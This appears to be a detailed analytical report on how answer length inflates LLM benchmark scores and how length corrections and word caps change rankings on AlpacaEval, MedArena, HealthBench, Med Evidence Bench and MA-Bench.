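LMSYS adapted its method from a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The correction, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

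Their regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + w × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + instruction term.

The model term measures the model's general quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function gives 0.76 for a length difference of one standard deviation, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three, so further length soon adds little to the predicted benefit. Arena uses one weight on length for all models. AlpacaEval estimates a separate weight for each, so adding a new model to its leaderboard leaves earlier scores unchanged.

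After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and predicted every comparison again. Suppose that on one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.5. The log-odds are then 0.1, a 52% chance of winning. Without the length term they are −0.4, a 40% chance. The length-adjusted win rate is the average of the predictions without the length term over all 805 instructions. As with an ordinary win rate, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 60% against another, the other scores 40%.

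To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models for answers that were as concise or as detailed as possible. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Default | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-adjusted | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Length-adjusted | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
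| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-adjusted | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-adjusted | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw score by 41 points. The length correction reduced that range to about 10 points, and for Mixtral it removed nearly all of the difference. Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail, so its score matched that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its default length.

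GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still scored 8 points below its default ones after the correction. Either the correction is incomplete, or the concise answers left out something useful and deserved a lower score. The test can't distinguish these explanations. A score that doesn't change with length is harder to manipulate, but a good benchmark should still give a short answer a lower score if it is worse.

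The correction rearranged much of the leaderboard. A version of the open Mistral model from the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Guanaco 7B kept its win rate of 2.9% but fell seven places as other models overtook it. Open models trained on preference data lost the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward length.

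Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Two simpler corrections improved agreement less. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave 0.96. Averaging two win rates, one for instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline and one for instructions where it wrote less, gave 0.95.

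The corrected ranking may still favor length, even though it agrees more closely with Arena. This comparison predates style control, so the Arena ratings included voters' own preference for long answers. The correction brought a judge model closer to human voters, probably by removing the part of its preference for length that exceeded theirs.

Researchers soon used the corrected score to test new training methods, such as *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several ways of training models on preferences. The benchmark is probably of little use for ranking today's leading models, because its baseline is a GPT-4 version from November 2023. Current models would likely beat it on most instructions, leaving little room to tell them apart. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same regression approach to Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of harder prompts, and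 again found that length was the most influential feature of style.

### Clinicians' votes on MedArena

Most of these votes came from the general public or from judge models. Doctors might be less impressed by length, or might have better reasons to want it. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site open only to clinicians, most of whom prove their credentials through a professional network or a US provider number. Each clinician asks their own question, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and picks one or chooses "tie" or "neither", with the option to explain the choice in writing. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 preferences on twelve models from 357 users. Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds and a mean of two and a half minutes on each comparison.

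The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the rejected answers, a statistically significant difference. Wu and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with terms for length, headers, lists, bold text and the presence of citations.

| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
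| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), an early announcement of the project, reported that clinicians significantly preferred longer responses, but that length was "not a significant predictor of model preference" once the regression included the other factors. The later paper draws the stronger conclusion that length "does not meaningfully contribute to the underlying perception of model quality".

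The data support only the earlier wording. The interval for length includes both zero and 0.249, the weight LMSYS estimated for the general public on a similar scale. With so few votes, the regression can't show whether clinicians ignore length or reward it as much as the general public does. The measured effects of length and formatting may also overlap, as they did on Chatbot Arena. If longer answers contain more bold text, some of the large weight on bold text could be due to length.

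The correction left the ranking largely unchanged, and ratings with and without it correlated at 0.96. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Its 20-point lead over GPT-4o, which amounts to winning 53% of the time, became a 17-point deficit. The confidence intervals extend about 35 to 55 points on either side of each rating, so neither order is well established. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, 50 points, but remained ninth of the ten models with enough votes for a published rating. The correction covers all five features at once, so these shifts may be due more to bold text than to length.

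Clinicians gave written reasons for only 153 of their choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Wu and colleagues infer from the weak length term that clinicians wanted something subtler than longer answers. That may be right, but detail usually takes more words. For example, one clinician preferred an answer because it explained what to do if the patient also had psoriasis. Adjusting the rankings for length therefore risks removing some of the credit for such detail.

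The reasons also differed by task. For clinical documentation, 75% concerned depth and detail, while for communication with patients, 60% concerned clarity and presentation. These percentages come from few comments, but they suggest that the value of a longer answer depends on the task. A single weight for all questions could therefore penalize useful detail in a clinical note and penalize an overlong letter to a patient too little.

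## How is length taken out of rubric scores, and how far do medical rankings move?

A rubric grades each answer alone, so a length correction can't use an opponent's answer as the baseline, as it can in a head-to-head comparison. Instead, researchers ask the same model for shorter and longer answers, measure how many points the extra text earns, and subtract points at that rate from every model's score. On OpenAI's HealthBench, this correction moves one of eight models from first place to last. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around clinicians' requests, the same eight models stay in the same order.

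### HealthBench and its variants

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health between a chatbot and either a layperson or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and a judge model grades it from 0 to 100 against a rubric written for that conversation. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that leading models handled badly. HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several doctors agreed on.

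HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 conversations that doctors wrote while trying out a chat assistant for clinicians. The doctors asked for advice on patients, drafts of documents and help with research. In about a third of the conversations, the doctor was trying to make the assistant fail.

### A penalty per character

OpenAI began publishing length-adjusted scores for these benchmarks in April 2026. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains, the company ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which make a model's final answers longer or shorter. From these runs it estimated how much the score rises with length, assuming a straight line, and turned the slope into a penalty:

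adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500.

An answer of 2,000 characters, a little over 300 words, keeps its raw score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them at the same rate.

| Benchmark | Penalty per 500 characters | Effect on a 4,000-character answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | −15.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | −12.0 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | −5.9 |
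| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.1, for example, has a raw HealthBench score of 64.2, and its answers average 4,222 characters. That is 2,222 characters over the reference length, or 4.44 steps of 500. At 2.99 points per step, the penalty is 13.3 points, and the adjusted score is 50.9.

The adjusted score estimates what a model would have scored with 2,000-character answers, assuming that length affects its score as it affected the scores of the OpenAI models in the verbosity runs. OpenAI varied the length deliberately, unlike the analysts who fitted regressions to votes. But the slope still combines the effects of added substance and filler on the score, and the penalty removes the average of both.

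Unlike AlpacaEval's length correction, OpenAI's uses one slope for all models and never levels off, so it subtracts the same amount for the fifth thousand characters as for the third.

The differences between the penalties mostly make sense. Extra text can meet few additional criteria on Consensus, where models already score about 95%, but many on Hard, where raw scores are between 30% and 42%. Professional is harder to explain, because its penalty is half that of HealthBench even though raw scores are in a similar range. One possible reason is that answers on Professional are already longer, averaging more than 3,200 characters, and a model probably puts its most valuable points first, so extra text would add less.

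### Eight OpenAI models on HealthBench

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives raw scores, adjusted scores and mean lengths for eight models. Three belong to the GPT-5.6 family. Sol is the flagship, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the cheapest and fastest.

| Model | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 1 | 8 |
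| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 4 | 2= |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 7 | 2= |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 8 | 6 |

The raw ranking is almost the same as a ranking by length, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The adjusted ranking is almost uncorrelated with the raw one (0.06). Much of this change is due to GPT-5.1. Among the other seven models, the correlation between the raw and adjusted rankings is 0.59.

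GPT-5.1 would lose first place even with a much smaller penalty. It leads GPT-5 by only 1.1 points and its answers are 1,318 characters longer, so any penalty above 0.42 points per 500 characters would put GPT-5 ahead. Its fall to last place depends more on the exact penalty, because it requires about 2.2 points per 500 characters. With the Professional penalty of 1.47, GPT-5.1 would rank fourth.

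The linear penalty may be too harsh on answers as long as GPT-5.1's. Among the other seven models, an extra 500 characters goes with about 3.5 more raw points, which is close to the official penalty. If that trend continued, GPT-5.1 would score about 9 raw points more than GPT-5, but it scores only 1.1 more. Either extra text adds fewer points beyond about 3,000 characters, in which case the penalty takes too much from GPT-5.1, or GPT-5.1 is a weaker model whose long answers raise its raw score. HealthBench Professional gives some support to the second explanation, because GPT-5.1 also wrote the longest answers there but had the lowest raw score.

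The results on HealthBench Hard are similar, though less extreme. GPT-5.1 drops from second to last, losing 16 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from seventh to third. On Consensus, all eight adjusted scores lie between 94.4 and 96.3, so their order means little.

### The same models on HealthBench Professional

| Model | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score | Rank on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
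| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,389 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 8 |

Two models swap places only if the one with longer answers leads by less than the penalty on the difference in length. No pair on Professional meets this condition. Apart from GPT-5.1, the models' average lengths differ by at most 590 characters, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.7 points, while their raw scores range from 50.0 to 64.1. GPT-5.1's penalty is much larger, but it already ranked last.

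Doubling the penalty on Professional to match HealthBench's would change the order only by swapping GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in sixth and seventh place, so the smaller penalty is not the main reason the order is stable.

The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is good evidence of a real improvement. Sol's answers were 15% shorter, yet its raw score was 6.9 points higher. Any advantage from length would have helped GPT-5.5, so correcting for length widens the gap to 8.7 points. The improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is less clear. GPT-5.5 scored 5.3 points higher but also wrote 510 more characters, and the correction reduces its gain to 3.7 points.

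### Why the two benchmarks behave differently

OpenAI believes HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models", meaning that the remaining differences between leading models' scores come more from flaws in the rubrics and grading than from ability. The company recommends HealthBench Professional instead. Gains on Professional have predicted gains on OpenAI's other internal tests much better than gains on HealthBench have, although outsiders can't check this.

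The adjusted scores are consistent with a ceiling on HealthBench. The three GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 by 3.9 to 8.7 points on Professional, but on HealthBench their scores range from 0.7 points below GPT-5.5's to 0.5 points above. When models hardly differ in ability on a test, anything else that affects the score can decide their order, and these models' HealthBench responses differed greatly in length. The correction removes most of the effect of length, but the adjusted ranking still isn't reliable, because six of the eight scores lie within 1.9 points of one another and OpenAI gives no confidence intervals for them. GPT-5's first place on HealthBench probably doesn't mean that it gives better health advice than GPT-5.6 Sol, which beats it by 14 points on Professional.

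All eight models, the benchmarks and the slope come from one company. Its models probably share tendencies, such as how soon an answer moves from essentials to extras, so a slope that fits them may fit other companies' models badly.

### The corrected GPT-6 Astra scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and revised the model's health scores on September 22, after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. The table uses the corrected figures from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and ranks Astra against the eight earlier models.

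| Benchmark | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score | Raw rank of nine | Adjusted rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 1 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 6 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,697 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 5 | 1 |

Judged only by raw HealthBench scores, Astra looks worse than GPT-5, which came out a year earlier. On HealthBench Professional, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 points with or without the length correction, because their answers are almost equally long.

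Astra's adjusted score on HealthBench Hard is 3.5 points above Sol's, so this subset may still separate models even if the full benchmark hardly does. Newer OpenAI models write much shorter HealthBench answers than GPT-5.1 did, which helps their adjusted scores. OpenAI says its prompts do not tell the models about the length penalty, though a developer could still train a model with the penalty in mind.

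### Med Evidence Bench

A benchmark with models from several companies is a better test of whether length decides medical rankings. Zhao and colleagues estimated a length penalty for their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, published in November 2026. Its materials are in Chinese, and it has two kinds of open-ended task. The 852 standardized scenarios contain an explicit question and only the facts needed to answer it, while the 365 real-world scenarios contain a full laboratory report from which the model must identify the clinical problem. An answer earns a share of the rubric's points, but a single safety-critical error reduces its score to zero.

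The penalty comes from the researchers' test of concise, default and detailed answers, in which two models answered about a third of the tasks of each kind. The median answer grew from 506 characters when concise to 1,905 when detailed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each model gained per 1,000 extra characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

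| Model | Standardized scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

On the standardized scenarios, DeepSeek's estimated gain was almost twice Qwen's. If two models differ this much on the same tasks, a single slope for all models is only a rough approximation.

Zhao and colleagues averaged the four slopes to get 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, or 0.058 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. The HealthBench penalty is almost the same, at 6.0 points, but this is probably a coincidence. A Chinese character usually carries as much meaning as several English letters, so 1,000 extra characters add much more content in Chinese.

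The researchers then adjusted all ten models' scores. As the reference length, they used the median answer length for each kind of task, which was 1,151 characters for the standardized scenarios and 1,730 for the real-world ones. They adjusted each answer's score separately and did not let any score fall below zero, which slightly reduces the penalty for models with many long, low-scoring answers.

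The ranking on the real-world scenarios did not change at all. On the standardized scenarios, the raw and adjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.93. These are the top six models on the standardized scenarios, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Mean length | Raw score | Adjusted score | Raw rank | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 2 | 4 |
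| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 37.8 | 37.6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 6 | 5 |

Baichuan-M4, a model built for medicine, leads the rest by 20 points, far more than the length correction could remove. The next three models are within about 1 point of one another, so their order depends on whether scores are corrected for length. Doubao's answers are more than twice as long as Kimi's, and the two swap places when scores are corrected.

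Rankings move a little more when the two kinds of scenario are combined, with a correlation of 0.89 between raw and adjusted ranks. Doubao falls from fourth to seventh, and Kimi-K3 replaces OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that Zhao and colleagues used through its website, in second place.

Zhao and colleagues describe the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis that does not remove the influence of length. They estimated the slope from only two models and applied it to ten. However, they fixed the method before they tested the models, so they could not have chosen a correction to get a convenient ranking.

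The next table compares the medical rankings. The adjustment gap is the difference between the most and least favorable changes the correction makes to any score.

| Benchmark | Correlation of length and raw score | Range of raw scores | Adjustment gap | Correlation of raw and adjusted ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.95 | 8.8 | 14.7 | 0.06 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.88 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 0.33 |
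| HealthBench Professional | −0.48 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| Med Evidence Bench, standardized | 0.41 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 0.93 |
| Med Evidence Bench, real-world | −0.32 | 26.5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |

Extra text raised scores on all of these benchmarks, but it changed the rankings substantially only on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. On those two benchmarks, the models that wrote the most had the highest raw scores, and the adjustment gap was larger than the range of raw scores. In the real-world scenarios of Med Evidence Bench, models with longer answers tended to score lower, so the correction had no ranking advantage to remove.

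These correlations come from only eight or ten models each, so they describe the published rankings and might not hold for a different set of models.

### Does the correction change the order of rival companies' models?

Few sources give both raw and adjusted health scores for rival companies' leading models. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, listed adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. It gave 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, the figure before OpenAI's correction. Fable 5 was level with Sol or slightly above it, so OpenAI's length penalty doesn't always put an OpenAI model ahead of its rivals. The reason Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 isn't clear from the adjusted scores alone. Its answers may have been worse, or they may have earned the same raw score but been about 1,500 characters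 longer.

Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks models on a different set of health tasks and places Claude Opus 5.5 first. It also reports how many output tokens each model uses per task, but that count probably includes hidden reasoning, so it does not measure answer length.

A fuller comparison by the developers of KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's open model Gemma 4, covers four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran all four with reasoning turned off, used GPT-5-mini as the judge, and applied OpenAI's length penalties. The lengths in the tables below are calculated from the difference between the raw and adjusted scores.

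HealthBench Professional:

| Model | Approximate length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5,500 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| KMed-31B | 4,400 | 50.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,300 | 37.9 | 34.2 |

HealthBench Hard:

| Model | Approximate length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 4,100 | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | 38.6 | 41.2 |
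| Claude Opus 5 | 2,800 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,600 | 23.0 | 18.5 |

On Professional, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.6 points before the length correction and trails it by 1.3 points afterward. On Hard, their raw scores are almost equal, but Sol leads by 9 points after the correction.

The reversal on Professional is fragile. Opus wrote about 2,300 characters more than Sol, so the two would tie if the penalty were 1.19 points per 500 characters instead of the official 1.47. If the true slope for these models is 20% lower than OpenAI's estimate, Opus keeps first place. In Med Evidence Bench, the estimated slopes of two models on the same tasks differed by much more than 20%. Even if OpenAI's slope is right, Sol's adjusted lead of 1.3 points on 525 conversations is probably within the margin of error.

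The slope depends on the judge, so it could also be too low for this comparison. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.1 on HealthBench Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 31.1 in OpenAI's own tests, so GPT-5-mini may be more generous than OpenAI's judge. If it also gives more credit for loosely relevant additions, the penalty should be larger. The safest conclusion is that Opus and Sol are close on Professional and that Opus needs much longer answers to reach its score.

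KMed-31B shows how much the choice of score can matter to a developer. It ranks first of the four models on Hard by raw score but third after the correction for length. Its raw score is 18.9 points higher than that of Gemma 4, the model it started from. Correcting for length cuts this gain to 6.8 points, a drop of almost two thirds.

Some of that removed credit was probably for useful content. HealthBench groups its criteria by what they measure. KMed-31B's score rose from 21 to 46 on completeness and from 35 to 44 on accuracy, but fell from 73 to 70 on communication quality. Filler alone would not have made the answers more accurate, although accuracy rose much less than completeness.

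The developers also tried two ways of rewarding a model during training. In one, the judge checked each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. The table shows the scores after 200 training steps.

| Reward during training | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for each criterion | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
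| One overall mark | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

The model trained with points for each criterion had higher raw scores than the model trained with a single overall mark, but lower scores after adjusting for length. Its answers grew to about twice as long, averaging roughly 8,700 characters on Hard compared with 4,400. The developers chose the overall mark for that stage of training. They suggest that a judge giving one mark stops rewarding additions once they no longer change its overall assessment.

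An adjusted score of 3.8 is hard to accept as a measure of medical ability because it is far below the untrained Gemma model's 18.5. OpenAI's own models average about 1,700 to 4,000 characters per answer on Hard. Applying the penalty at 8,700 characters extends the same straight line to more than twice the longest of those averages.

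## Does the ranking hold when every model gets the same word limit?

A benchmark can also set the same word cap for every model. The corrections in the last two sections estimate what a model would have scored at another length, while with a cap the judge grades answers written within the limit. MA-Bench, the military planning benchmark, tested twenty models with and without a 3,000-word cap. Their order stayed mostly the same, but the gap between the best and worst scores was about a third smaller with the cap.

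A word limit tests whether models that usually write a lot still rank high when they can't. It changes content as well as length, because a model with less room has to leave things out. Sharma and colleagues called for a different experiment, which would vary length while keeping the information constant.

### How MA-Bench grades a brief

Scale AI released MA-Bench in October 2026. Each of its ten invented crises comes with a packet of documents totaling 36,000 to 243,000 characters. Planning experts wrote 1,257 criteria, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Some can be met with a fact from one document, and others require combining several facts. The largest group, 36%, requires a judgment that no document states. In the Cuban scenario, for example, a brief should point out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change that nobody has approved yet.

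| Type of criterion | Points | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 9 | 484 |
| Important | 5 | 536 |
| Slightly important | 2 | 80 |
| Detrimental mistake | −5 | 82 |
| Critically detrimental mistake | −9 | 75 |

Penalties make up 13% of the total weight, which is probably too little to discourage extra material without a cap.

The judge, GPT-5.6, checks each brief against the whole rubric without seeing the packet. It gives no partial credit, so a brief that names two of the three items a criterion requires earns nothing for that criterion. To test the judge, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four trained military planners make 190 of the same judgments. The planners split evenly on 26. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.54, while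 pairs of planners averaged 0.43.

The judge and the planners agreed less about mistakes. In 22 verdicts on critically detrimental mistakes, the planners' majority found the mistake 9% of the time and the judge 45%. The planners' notes suggest that the wording of these criteria confused graders, because a "pass" means that the brief made the mistake. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the sixteen main models in nearly the same order (0.94). None of these checks compared long briefs with short ones, so the judge could still be more generous to long briefs.

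### Scores under the cap

Each model's prompt includes the limit, and the researchers discard everything after the first 3,000 words before grading. The table shows thirteen of the twenty models. The lengths include the discarded text.

| Rank | Model | Mean words written | Briefs over the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 | 0.574 |
| 2 | Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 | 0.540 |
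| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 | 0.514 |
| 4 | GLM-5.3 | 3,155 | 21 of 30 | 0.505 |
| 5 | GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 | 0.485 |
| 7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 | 0.460 |
| 9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4,569 | 29 of 30 | 0.434 |
| 11 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 39 of 50 | 0.428 |
| 12 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2,416 | 0 of 30 | 0.410 |
| 14 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 | 0.371 |
| 15 | GPT-5.4 | 2,111 | 0 of 30 | 0.370 |
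| 16 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 23 of 30 | 0.359 |
| 20 | Gemma 4 31B | 1,663 | 0 of 30 | 0.302 |

Most scores have confidence intervals of about ±0.08, too wide to separate models with neighboring scores. Claude Fable 5.1's rank also reflects its content filter, which stopped nine of its fifty briefs partway through. Excluding those nine, it would score 0.510, level with Claude Opus 5.

### The same models without the cap

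When the researchers removed the limit, eighteen of the twenty models scored higher, and the average gain was 0.098. The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, wrote fewer than 1,800 words without the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 2,090 words with it, so the 3,000-word limit may have served partly as a target.

The capped and uncapped rankings have a correlation of 0.95, but sixteen of the twenty models could each move two places without lowering it below that. Claude Opus 5 rose from third to first, and its score increased from 0.514 to 0.699, almost twice the average gain.

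The rank correlation between a model's average output length and its score was 0.70 without the cap and 0.26 with it, even though the ranking barely changed. An invented example with five models shows how this can happen.

| Model | Words without cap | Score without cap | Words with cap | Score with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 0.70 | 2,400 | 0.52 |
| B | 6,000 | 0.62 | 2,900 | 0.48 |
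| C | 5,000 | 0.55 | 2,300 | 0.44 |
| D | 4,000 | 0.45 | 2,800 | 0.38 |
| E | 2,000 | 0.30 | 2,200 | 0.30 |

The models rank in the same order by score with and without the word cap. Without the cap, they also rank in that order by length, so the rank correlation between length and score is 1. With the cap, the correlation drops to 0.5. All the lengths then fall within 700 words of one another, and their order depends mostly on how close each model comes to the limit.

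The better models in this example write more when there is no word limit, and they are still better under one. The MA-Bench results fit that pattern. Because the capped and uncapped scores correlate at 0.95, the capped scores must correlate with the *uncapped* lengths at between 0.44 and 0.89. A model's natural length therefore predicts how well it does even under a limit. This supports the explanation that more capable models write more because they have more to include.

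The correlation of 0.26, however, overstates the cap's effect because it counts words that the judge never read. Eleven models went over the limit in more than half of their briefs. Treating those eleven as tied for longest raises the correlation to a little over 0.4. They also scored higher on average than the other nine (0.45 compared with 0.39). Some of the link between length and score therefore remains under the cap, either because more capable models use all the space or because using all the space earns points.

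The cap also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models by about a third. Scores ranged from 0.302 to 0.574 with the cap, a spread of 0.27, and from below 0.302 to 0.699 without it, a spread of at least 0.40.

### What the extra words earn

The researchers give both lengths for two models that never exceeded the limit, so none of these models' gain comes from restoring text that the limit had cut off.

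| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Words with the cap | 2,333 | 2,111 |
| Words without the cap | 7,084 | 5,898 |
| Score with the cap | 0.485 | 0.370 |
| Gain without the cap | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| Score per 1,000 words with the cap | 0.208 | 0.175 |
| Gain per 1,000 extra words | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Without the word limit, Astra wrote 4,751 more words, which added about a thirteenth as many points per word as its capped brief scored. GPT-5.4 wrote 3,787 more, which added less than a fifth as many points per word as its own capped brief. An average scenario offers about 720 positive points, so Astra gained roughly 56 points, the equivalent of meeting eleven "important" criteria, or one for every 420 extra words. GPT-5.4 met the equivalent of one for every 210. This steep drop in points per word is a problem for any correction that subtracts a fixed number of points per character.

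The evidence that long answers narrow the gap between weak and strong models is thin. GPT-5.4 appears to gain more from extra space than the stronger Astra. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, however, their gains were much closer together (0.133 and 0.107), and Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models, gained more than either.

More reasoning sometimes improved a brief without making it much longer. Under the cap, switching GPT-5.4 from medium to high reasoning effort added only 135 words but raised its score by 0.045, over a third of what it gained from 3,787 extra words. The same switch lowered Astra's score slightly.

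### Obeying the limit

The researchers cut 289 of the 660 capped briefs (44%), so a capped score depends partly on whether a model can keep to a word limit. That skill is useful in an office, but it is not planning ability.

Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs but ranked fourteenth. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite this as evidence that length alone does not produce coverage. But the judge did not receive 43% of the model's text, so its low score may partly reflect missing sections. Each brief must have twelve sections, and the last three account for 23% of the positive criteria. A model that writes too much at the start can lose most of those points. Models do receive a warning in the prompt that extra text will be discarded, along with an instruction to cover every section before adding depth.

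The cutting also makes Claude Opus 5's rise harder to interpret. Without the cap, Opus could write more, but it also kept the endings it had lost in 27 of 30 briefs. Regrading the capped briefs with the discarded text restored would separate the two effects.

Models that stop early may lose points too. GPT-6 Astra left 667 of its 3,000 words unused. If those words had added points at the same rate as the later words of its uncapped brief, its score would have risen by about 0.01 and it would have stayed in fifth place. At the average rate for its capped brief, its score would have risen by 0.14 and it would have ranked first. The true gain probably lies between these figures, so giving every model the same limit does not make the comparison equal.

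Other studies find that models differ in how well they follow length instructions. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models were generally unreliable at following them, especially when the requested text was long. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models for short critiques of images within a stated word range. GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B complied every time, while three older models complied less than half the time. One of the three hit the study's hard limit so often that 92% of its critiques stopped mid-sentence. Newer models may now be able to keep a paragraph to the requested length, but many still overrun at 3,000 words in MA-Bench.

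### Should a benchmark limit length at all?

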